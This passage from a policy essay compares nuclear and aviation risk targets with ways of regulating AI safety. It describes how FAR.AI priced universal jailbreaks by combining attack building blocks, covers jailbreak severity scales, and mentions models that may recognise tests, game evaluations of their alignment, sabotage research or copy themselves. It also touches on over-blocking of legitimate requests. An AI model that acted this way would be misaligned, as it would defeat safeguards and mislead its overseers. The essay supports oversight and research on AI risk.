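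US radiation rules similarly require facilities to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" beneath a fixed maximum. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish this requirement. The maximum doses would stay the same, and facilities would have to take stricter precautions as their workers' doses approached them (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The NRC's chairman said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". The agency expects the remaining standards and industry practice to keep doses down.

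According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the NRC's proposal rejects a "go/no-go" system that would have relied entirely on dose limits. The NRC kept the assumption that the risk from radiation rises in proportion to the dose. If that is right, a dose just under the limit is nearly as harmful as one just over it, which is the usual argument for a duty to reduce doses below the limit. The refusal test in China's AI standard has no similar duty to exceed the pass mark. A service passes whether it refuses 95% of the forbidden questions or all of them.

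### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk is the same whether a factory endangers ten people or 100,000. To account for large accidents, regulators plot how often accidents might happen against how severe they would be. F.R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested a criterion based on this kind of plot for reactors in 1967, although he measured severity by the amount of radioactive iodine released, not by deaths.

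The usual version is an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows N, a number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both scales go up in multiples of ten. A regulator draws a line across the chart, and an operator's curve should stay below it.

HSE's best-known point on such a chart is 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, above which it considers the risk intolerable. Analysts often extend this into a line on which an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer:

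F × N = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01

Engineers at a hypothetical chemical plant estimate a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills at least 10 people, and the line allows 1 in 1,000. For at least 50 deaths, they estimate 1 in 20,000, and the line allows 1 in 5,000. For at least 500, they estimate 1 in 40,000, but the line allows only 1 in 50,000. The plant therefore passes at 10 and 50 deaths but fails at 500, so its owner has to deal with the rarest of the three accidents first.

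Some people think the line should be steeper, because many deaths in a single disaster damage a society more than the same number of separate deaths. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a small adjustment for this, raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then count as about 4,000 deaths. The 1986 goals have no such weighting and limit the risk to an average neighbour, however many neighbours there are.

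If HSE's line were extended to human extinction, with 8 billion deaths, it would allow a yearly chance of about 1 in 800 billion, far below Stuart Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million. But HSE chose its point for accidents at industrial sites, and nobody has a good reason to think that the line stays straight over another eight powers of ten. The comparison does at least show that Russell's limit isn't unusually strict by the standards of industrial safety.

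### How a reactor or an aircraft passes

Engineers estimate how often a reactor will damage its core by calculation, since an accident expected once in 10,000 years is too rare to wait for. They break the accident down into smaller events, such as a pump failing to start or a valve sticking, estimate how often each one happens from tests and past use, and combine the estimates. For example, if two pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts and either one can cool the reactor, both should fail together once in a million attempts, provided no shared cause makes them fail at the same time.

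Regulators mostly check that the manufacturer followed the design rules, that the parts passed their tests and that mechanics do the required inspections. The NRC presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations protects the public adequately, and the FAA insists that its numbers supplement engineering judgement rather than replace it. Regulators rarely ask for zero risk. One exception is the Delaney clause, a 1958 US law that barred food additives found to cause cancer.

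Calculated risks can be unreliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear regulation, compared Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same basic design and owner. In the original calculations, an accident at Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as at Sequoyah, but after some recalculation the difference fell to a factor of two. The group also found that an emergency shutdown system in some reactors had been much less reliable in use than on paper. Regulators can still use the calculations to identify which pump matters most, but it would be unwise to license one plant at a calculated risk of 1 in 11,000 and refuse another at 1 in 9,000.

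### Downer's objection

John Downer, who studies how engineers and regulators come to trust complex machines, argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2016) that the calculations used to predict a new airliner's reliability cannot work even in principle, however good the data.

Engineers can't establish the figure by testing, because one aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. Nor can they establish it by calculation, because they have to assume that their tests resemble real flights and that their model includes everything that matters. Backup systems make the difficulty worse. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that redundancy shapes how regulators assess all complex machines. But engineers can multiply two modest failure rates into a tiny one only if they know the failures are independent, and they can't test that to one part in a billion. Downer (2024)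 argues more generally in *Rational Accidents* that even the most rigorous assessment may contain errors that nobody can detect.

Downer accepts that airliners hardly ever crash, which is why he calls aviation a paradox. Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so people would soon notice if the real accident rate were far above one in 10 million hours. He argues that the industry learns from experience. Engineers investigate faults and crashes, correct the design, and then build a new aircraft that closely resembles the old one. The calculation for the new aircraft is about right because engineers have already found most of the mistakes in the old ones.

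The Boeing 737 MAX is a good test of this explanation. Boeing gave a familiar aircraft a new automatic control function that could act on a single faulty sensor. The safety assessment was wrong about this new part of the design, and assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction faster than they did. The industry discovered the errors through two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Congress then ordered clearer documentation of possible failures and of how quickly pilots respond to them, and the FAA included this in its 2024 guidance.

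Engineers have much less operating experience to learn from with reactors. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had five core meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, worse than the US benchmark of one per 10,000. But most of those reactors never had to meet the benchmark, and five meltdowns are too few to establish whether reactors in general miss it.

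Downer's argument is convincing against treating one in a billion as a measurement, but less so against using such figures to compare designs. The better regulators have long known about the weakness of these figures. In 1987 the NRC's advisory committee wrote of "a fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". It still wanted safety goals because it thought they would help engineers and regulators make more consistent decisions.

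### Whether these methods work for AI

Downer also warns that aviation's methods transfer to other technologies much less well than people believe. AI is a hard case, partly because attackers search for the conditions in which it will fail. If someone finds a universal jailbreak, last month's failure rate no longer predicts this month's. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events in its safety analysis. The NRC's advisory committee cited sabotage as one reason nobody could confidently show a core-melt risk far below 1 in 10,000.

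Nuclear regulators have a way to deal with attackers, but it doesn't produce a probability. The NRC describes the strength and equipment of an attacking force, which it calls the design-basis threat, and requires plants to defend against it. An AI regulator could require safeguards to hold for a stated number of hours against a team with stated skills. That requirement would be clear and testers could try to check it, but it wouldn't show how many such teams exist or whether a more skilled one will appear.

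Attackers also make it unsafe to estimate the reliability of backup systems by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose a model's own training and a separate safety classifier each miss 1% of harmful requests. One harmful request in 10,000 gets past both if the misses are independent, but it may be one in 100 if the same trick fools both. Two AI systems trained on similar text could easily share a weakness, and under the FAA's definition a developer who can't show that they don't has only one safeguard. Copies of a model share weaknesses too, so a jailbreak can work on every copy the day someone publishes it, whereas a worn part may bring down one aircraft and the crash may alert the owners of the rest.

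AI developers also lack an accident record for engineered pandemics or loss of control, whereas aviation's one-in-a-billion target began with a rate of four accidents per million hours. Developers could collect such a record for more common harms, such as leaked passwords or bad medical advice, because popular models answer so many requests that even rare mistakes soon add up. Everyone hopes to avoid learning about the worst harms from accidents, so aviation's methods suit AI best where the harm is small enough to learn from.

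Even a good record would go out of date quickly. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, but AI companies may replace a model within months. The replacement can be an improvement, as when prompt injection succeeded less than a tenth as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. But when models differ that much, experience with one is weak evidence about the next, and a new model may have abilities that make an old weakness more dangerous.

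The hardest part of nuclear regulation to copy for AI may be the chain of causes. A nuclear engineer can follow an accident from a failed pump to a damaged core, a breached containment, a cloud of radioactive material and a number of cancers, with some physics and a rough probability for each step. No similar chain runs from a chatbot's answer to a death, because most of the steps are decisions by people and the model has no parts with known failure rates. The nuclear chain has gaps too. After Chernobyl, the NRC recognised that contaminated land can be one of the main harms of an accident, but it has never set a safety goal for it, partly because its staff thought the tools for predicting it were too weak.

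Aviation has already faced a milder version of this problem with ordinary software. A program doesn't wear out, and its faults are usually mistakes that someone made while writing it. In 1998 an FAA working group was concerned that the usual safety analysis might not be enough for complex, highly connected systems. Regulators and manufacturers added "development assurance", which means controlling and checking how engineers write the requirements, turn them into a design and test the result. This process is meant to catch mistakes and doesn't estimate a failure rate for each one.

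That looks like a better model for AI than a one-in-a-billion target, but it has the same problem as the plan for guaranteed safe AI. Nobody can yet write down what a chatbot should do the way engineers can for an autopilot.

ALARP requires less information. A developer who can't estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe may still be able to measure how many more attacks an extra classifier stops and how many harmless requests it blocks. With those measurements, the developer and regulator can begin to argue about whether blocking those requests is grossly disproportionate to the protection gained. But they still couldn't place the system in one of HSE's three bands, so the regulator wouldn't know whether the remaining risk was low enough for the system to run at all.

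## The case for targets graded by severity

Nuclear and aviation regulators demand stronger assurance against catastrophes than against minor faults, and many people who want numerical targets for AI would do the same. A chatbot that fails once in 100 requests is a nuisance if the failure is bad gardening advice, but could be a disaster if it is help with a nerve agent. On this view, whether a 99% target is strict or lax depends on what happens in the other 1% of cases.

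### Deriving a target from a limit on risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, gave the first full account of how graded limits could work for advanced AI. They noticed that companies had begun to define which model abilities were too dangerous, but not how much danger was acceptable. They recommend that a company start with a risk threshold, such as a limit on how much a model may raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage. The company would then work out which abilities would push the risk over that limit, make those its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on them when deciding whether to release a model.

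Companies need capability thresholds because testers can measure capabilities more reliably than risk. The limit on risk helps companies decide where to set those thresholds, much as the US safety goals guide the detailed rules for reactors.

A risk model connects the two thresholds by tracing the steps from a model's abilities to the harm. In an invented example, a government decides that an AI model may cause at most 10 extra deaths a year through chemical attacks. Analysts estimate that 200 people a year seriously attempt such an attack, that 1% of them succeed without AI, and that a successful attack kills 20 people on average. A model that raised the success rate to 1.25% would add one attack every two years, or 10 deaths a year, so the capability threshold is set at that rate. If the next model would raise the success rate to 3%, adding four attacks and 80 deaths a year, the company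 could still release it with safeguards that keep seven out of eight attackers from getting its help.

If the weapon were biological and a successful attack killed 20,000 people, the same limit of 10 deaths would require safeguards that stop 7,999 out of 8,000 attackers, or 99.9875%. Grading by severity therefore still requires near-certainty for the worst harms. Its supporters and Stuart Russell would ask for much the same protection against pandemics. They disagree with people who want near-certainty everywhere about milder harms, for which a graded target might allow safeguards that stop only 87.5% of attackers.

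The least certain figure in the example is the number of would-be attackers, 200. Nobody knows this number to within a factor of ten, and if it is really 2,000, the safeguards against chemical attacks have to stop 98.75% of them instead of 87.5%. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them, though they would give the estimates more weight if the methods improved.

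Koessler and colleagues see several good reasons for a company to write down its risk limit. A written limit is harder to bargain away later. Counting deaths or dollars lets the company compare the risk of a cyberattack with that of a poison and notice if it is spending most of its safety budget on the smaller one, though they concede that risk estimates would do this even without a limit. The company also stays free to choose its safeguards, which is useful while the technology is changing quickly. But they acknowledge that a company that can't move the limit has a stronger motive to understate the risk.

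Graded limits can also make a rule less strict. Koessler and colleagues thought some capability thresholds might be too strict, because companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that was. A catastrophe may be unlikely because criminals have no access to the model, or because society has prepared its defences.

Crossing a limit can also trigger a response short of a ban. A company could set one level of risk at which it must tell its board or a regulator, and a higher one at which it must stop, much like the bands that British safety inspectors use. Someone still has to decide how much risk a model's benefits can justify, how much a company must spend on reducing that risk, and what to do when the estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to make those choices.

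### What companies adopted

At the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to set out the levels at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define those levels by risk estimates, model capabilities or other measures, and they mostly chose capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of the forum, an association of leading AI companies, has published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk, and these frameworks rely on capability thresholds.

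The companies adopted capability thresholds more readily than the risk limits meant to justify them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. For example, nobody could work out from Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons how many deaths a year the company would consider acceptable.

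*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have the government define the grades. Federal scientists, security agencies and health agencies would have six months to set and publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would list the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies to check the safeguards, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants.

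The proposal takes its levels from the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and from laboratory biosafety levels. Biosafety levels require stronger containment for deadlier germs without using probabilities. An AI regulator that copied them wouldn't have to guess the number of attackers, but it also couldn't tell from the level alone whether the risk remaining with the strongest safeguards was small enough.

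### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A yearly limit on risk is little help to a company that has just learnt of a jailbreak and must decide how urgently to fix it. After its dispute with the US government over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for such cases. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported the release on 3 July 2026 and described the scale as a tool for companies and governments to discuss the risks. The companies drafting it with Anthropic include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

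The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers jailbreaks that help with hacking. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The answers match expert work or greatly speed up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
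| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | It is already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from the jailbreak, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could cause harm. The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Because the scale is roughly logarithmic, adding scores is like multiplying the quantities behind them, just as a risk estimate multiplies the size of a harm by its likelihood. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and records CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is well known and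 works every time.

Anthropic treats the calculated level as a minimum, which an assessor can raise but not lower. An assessor might raise it because a jailbreak produced a single very dangerous output, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is narrow and unreliable. Other reasons are that the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, or that attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one and do much more damage.

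Anthropic already applies different standards to different requests. It wants Fable 5's classifiers to block every request for ransomware or for sabotage of power and water systems. For now, it also wants them to block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, because it can't yet reliably tell those professionals from criminals. It expects to allow many lower-risk requests, such as looking for flaws that other tools could find, although a large share of them fall inside the safety margin. Ordinary secure programming should pass. A single target for all these requests would be too lax for ransomware or too strict for ordinary programming.

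Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that did the same today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the capability gain would be zero. The model does the same thing in both cases, but Anthropic explains that "the level changes because the baseline moved".

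In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum also proposed a rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 scale the software industry has used for nearly two decades to rate security flaws. The forum's system grades a jailbreak by its capability gain, its scope and how easily an attacker can deploy it, three criteria that also appear in Anthropic's draft. Anthropic's rivals are more likely to adopt a scale backed by the industry's association than one from Anthropic and its partners. Severity levels would become targets only if someone attached duties to them, such as fixing a CJS-4 jailbreak within a day and a CJS-1 within a month.

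### When the baseline moves

Comparing a model with the tools attackers already have makes sense for a single jailbreak, but over many releases it can allow a large increase in danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "risk creep". If each new model may add up to 10% to the risk from the models already on the market, the risk could reach 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty, even if every developer keeps to the limit.

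A fixed baseline avoids this, but the forum points out that it could hold back a developer whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. It can also make the rules pointless. If any scanner can find Log4Shell, a model's refusal to look for it protects nobody and inconveniences people trying to repair their own systems.

The argument for a moving baseline is convincing for Log4Shell because defenders have the same scanners and have had years to install the patch. It is weaker when the new tool is an AI model released last month. Anthropic's first outline of the scale, as quoted by Resilient Cyber, counted "other, weaker AI models" among the existing tools. If a rival's badly protected model counts, it lowers the severity rating of everyone else's jailbreaks. Several developers could each correctly report that their model adds little, even though together the models make attacks much easier.

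A regulator could keep two baselines. The tools available today are the right comparison for deciding how quickly to fix a jailbreak, since an urgent repair is wasted if the attacker can use another tool. The tools available on some fixed date are a better comparison for deciding whether the total risk has become too high, but testers would find it harder each year to reconstruct what attackers could have done without AI.

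### The price of a jailbreak

Rival models with weak protections are easy to find. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The study counted a jailbreak as universal if it got a usable answer to at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

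The team broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, most of them from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each one on a sample of eight requests from a domain. Combinations that succeeded on half of those were tried on another 24, and those that succeeded on half again were run on all 72 requests in the domain. This screening can discard a good attack that happens to do badly on the first eight requests.

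| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), described the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain. The technical report supports a weaker claim, because it counts a jailbreak if it is universal in just one of the five domains. In biology, even the expert's combinations produced no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, though they had produced ten for the previous version, Grok 4.3. For hacking, the price was only $24. A single price for the model hides this difference between domains, which matters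 to anyone who grades targets by severity.

The $14,000 is a lower limit, not an average cost like the $58, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the real success rate may still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by a common statistical rule of thumb. An attacker would then need about 330 tries on average. The limit depends on how much testing the team could afford. If 10,000 combinations had been tested and all had failed, it would have been roughly ten times higher, although the models would have been no safer. $14,000 is also not much money for an organised group that wants to kill a lot of people.

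The prices also depend on who is attacking and with what tools. Timm and colleagues assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they leave out the cost of building one. On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations worked, compared with more than three in four of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's success rate was about 26 times that of random search. An expert's time costs money, but a skilled attacker would need far fewer attempts than the published prices are based on. The team also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, though these are often more powerful. It therefore presents the prices as a way to compare models, not as estimates of what a real attacker would pay.

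The same attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two models and none for the other two, a gap too large for plausible grading errors to explain. A human check of 600 answers found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as jailbreaks. The graders did not check whether the answers were correct or would give an attacker new abilities. FAR.AI's measure therefore roughly covers breadth and discoverability on Anthropic's scale but leaves out capability gain, the axis that can reduce a severity score to zero.

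Another tester's figures can't fill the gaps. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for chemical weapons requests to OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan counts an attempt as a break if it gets one harmful answer, but FAR.AI would count it only if the same technique worked on most of the domain. A model could therefore have no universal jailbreaks and still score above zero with Gray Swan, and there is no way to convert Gray Swan's percentages into FAR.AI's dollar figures.

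### A floor for safeguards

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the prices. Version 1.0 requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the listed types reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Every weakness the team found was to a class of attack that other companies already defend against. Their defences include filters on requests and answers, and monitors that check a model's reasoning or internal activity for signs of danger.

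The standard is only a minimum. A model that fails it has weaknesses that its developer could have prevented with known methods, but one that passes may still fall to a new kind of attack, or to an old one that FAR.AI didn't include. The leaderboard also defines failure leniently, since a jailbreak that worked on 70% of the requests in a domain wouldn't count as universal. A model can therefore give many harmful answers and still meet a requirement to have no universal jailbreaks, even though that requirement may sound like a demand for perfection.

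This makes the standard easier to enforce than a yearly limit on deaths. A regulator doesn't need to know how many terrorists there are to ask why one company lacks a filter that its competitors have used for a year. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to choose which models to test more closely. British safety inspectors similarly expect operators to follow established good practice.

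FAR.AI also uses a moving baseline, but its rules get stricter because it plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences improve. When one company deploys a better defence, the others have to catch up. On Anthropic's scale, by contrast, a more capable tool on the open market can make the same jailbreak count as less severe. But because FAR.AI's standard is based on common practice, it can't rise above what the best companies already do. If their safeguards are too weak for the most dangerous models, every developer can meet the standard and the public still won't be safe.

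### Who assigns the grade

Companies that grade the severity of their own failures have an interest in grading them low. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, decide alone when to update the safeguards and don't promise to act. He says only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers, so he has seen how they respond, but he also has a stake in giving outside testers more influence.

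Anthropic's rule against lowering a total score doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a company can still influence the four scores that go into the total. Capability gain is the easiest to dispute, because a company can argue for zero whenever it finds another tool that does roughly the same thing, as Anthropic did when it showed that weaker models could reproduce the results of the Fable 5 jailbreak. Such an argument may be correct, but it would be more persuasive from an assessor who didn't sell the model.

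Resilient Cyber compares the situation to software vendors running the system that scores their own vulnerabilities. It favors having an independent standards body maintain the scale, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance and is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws, including those other than jailbreaks. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so he or she isn't neutral either. Still, the concern applies as much to the Frontier Model Forum's version as to Anthropic's, because the forum's members make the models that the scale would grade.

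An independent assessor wouldn't solve everything, as the software industry learnt from CVSS. For years, US government agencies had to repair flaws by deadlines that depended largely on their CVSS scores. Research cited by Resilient Cyber found that choosing repairs by that score alone was no better than choosing them at random. The government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced those deadlines with a procedure that also considers whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can reach the affected system. This suggests that legal deadlines shouldn't depend on a CJS level alone. The case for grading still stands, since the new procedure also sorts flaws by urgency, but with better information.

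For a jailbreak, the customer has much of that information. The same technique might make a shop's chatbot write something embarrassing, or make an AI agent with access to a company's servers shut them down. The developer can score the technique but often doesn't know what its customers have connected to the model, so each customer would have to adjust the score for its own systems. Resilient Cyber notes that most organisations never did this with CVSS, and doubts that they will do it for jailbreaks.

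## The case for judgement without a headline number

Testers can at least run a jailbreak before they score it, but nobody can run a loss of human control over AI to see how likely it is. Some researchers think present estimates of this risk are too weak to support a numerical limit. They would have developers explain in writing why a system is safe enough, show the evidence, and let outsiders look for flaws in the argument.

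In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and thinks even that is generous. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, but writes in a personal capacity. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended), but a good score may show only that the model learned during training to do well on such tests. The risk over the next few months also depends on whether AI suddenly becomes much better at improving AI, which nobody can predict with confidence.

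Cotra wants the whole industry to eventually follow shared, enforced safety standards. She thinks people are trying to verify companies' claims too early, because most are too vague to confirm or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to first produce far more evidence about how large the risk is and which precautions work.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It begins with a claim, for example that a company's staff can use a new model without a serious risk of catastrophe. The developer breaks that claim into smaller ones that together would establish it, supports each with evidence such as test results or monitoring records, and states how confident it is in each.

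The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, follows this pattern. One of its eight main claims is that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. Four smaller claims support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such a misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
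- The particular training these models went through is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The company's direct assessment of the models' alignment makes it unlikely.

Another of Anthropic's main claims is that if a model did have such a misalignment, other precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

None of the four supporting claims is as confident as the conclusion. Several weak pieces of evidence can together justify a more confident conclusion, but only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose each piece had a 30% chance of looking reassuring even if the model were badly misaligned. If the four were independent, all of them would look reassuring less than 1% of the time. If they shared a flaw, they could all look reassuring 30% of the time. A model that recognises when people are testing it might be able to make all four look reassuring, and Anthropic lists among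 the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

A reader who doubts that the evidence is independent can say exactly where the argument fails, which is hard to do with a bare "99.9% safe". A long written case can also include bad news that no percentage would capture. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary in Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, describes several embarrassing episodes in the August report. In one, the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run. In another, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

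Safety cases can also go badly wrong, because the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it missed serious dangers, partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe. The safety case had become paperwork to support that assumption. An AI company with a finished model and impatient customers faces the same temptation, so a safety case is worth little unless somebody independent looks for flaws in it.

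### What the European and Californian rules require

Europe and California both rely on written arguments from developers. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to specifying criteria for accepting systemic risk, meaning large-scale harms that the most advanced models might cause. They also commit to "determining whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" and to deciding on that basis whether to develop, sell or use the model, but that commitment doesn't specify a probability or a number of deaths.

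Developers must still sort risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They decide how much risk to accept, but they have to do so in advance, so that they can't raise their tolerance when a model they want to release turns out to be dangerous. They are supposed to release a model only if every systemic risk is at an acceptable level.

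Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting, had both supported more quantitative approaches. Bengio had co-written the plan for guaranteed safe AI, and Anderljung the proposal for risk thresholds. The absence of a number may therefore be partly due to compromise, or to a belief that nobody could yet justify a particular one.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is less demanding. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition quantifies the harm but not its likelihood, and the law sets no acceptable level of catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore comply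 by publishing a lax framework and following it, but can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks that framework.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach as a way out of a dilemma. Legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence, which government bodies can check and legislators can use in later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But the checking is less developed, and *Trust but Verify* concedes that California still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

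### What three companies say they will show

The rules let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, so how the developers word their own policies matters a great deal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each describe what they should be able to show about a dangerous model, using a phrase that someone has to interpret. In its index, the Future of Life Institute found a different weakness in each company's arrangements.

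| Company and framework | What it should show | Weakness the index's reviewers identified |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (2026) | A "strong argument" about the risk, set out in published risk reports | Thresholds are qualitative, and the company withdrew its pledge to pause |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a highly capable model is deployed | Leadership can override the internal Safety Advisory Group |
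| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | A safety case showing that risks have come down to "manageable levels" before an external launch | It is unclear who can halt a release independently of the executives |

OpenAI comes closest to setting a number. Its 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. As in California, these figures describe the size of the disaster, not its likelihood. Two executives could read the same test results, interpret the framework correctly, and still disagree about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

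Google DeepMind explicitly asks for a safety case, which gives a reviewer something definite to examine. The differences between "strong", "sufficiently" and "manageable" probably matter less than who decides whether the standard is met and what happens if it isn't.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Until early 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". If it couldn't show this, it had to stop. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company lacked sufficient assurance. The company now relies mainly on a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and it can rewrite the policy at any time.

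*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin listed the change among signs that the company was putting speed ahead of safety. He also objected to the separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet its legal duties. He said it was weaker than the scaling policy and had no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Internal use matters because a model can do damage inside a company long before any customer has it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere.

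Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. He argued more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, where rivals feel pressure to match its precautions. By that reasoning, a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful companies and lose its influence over them. He also listed sacrifices the company had made for safety when no rule required them, such as supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was politically unpopular, and blocking so many biology requests that it lost business.

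Critics replied that people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions. Amodei may be right about the effects of pausing alone, but when the company made the promise in 2023, it presumably expected to have competitors.

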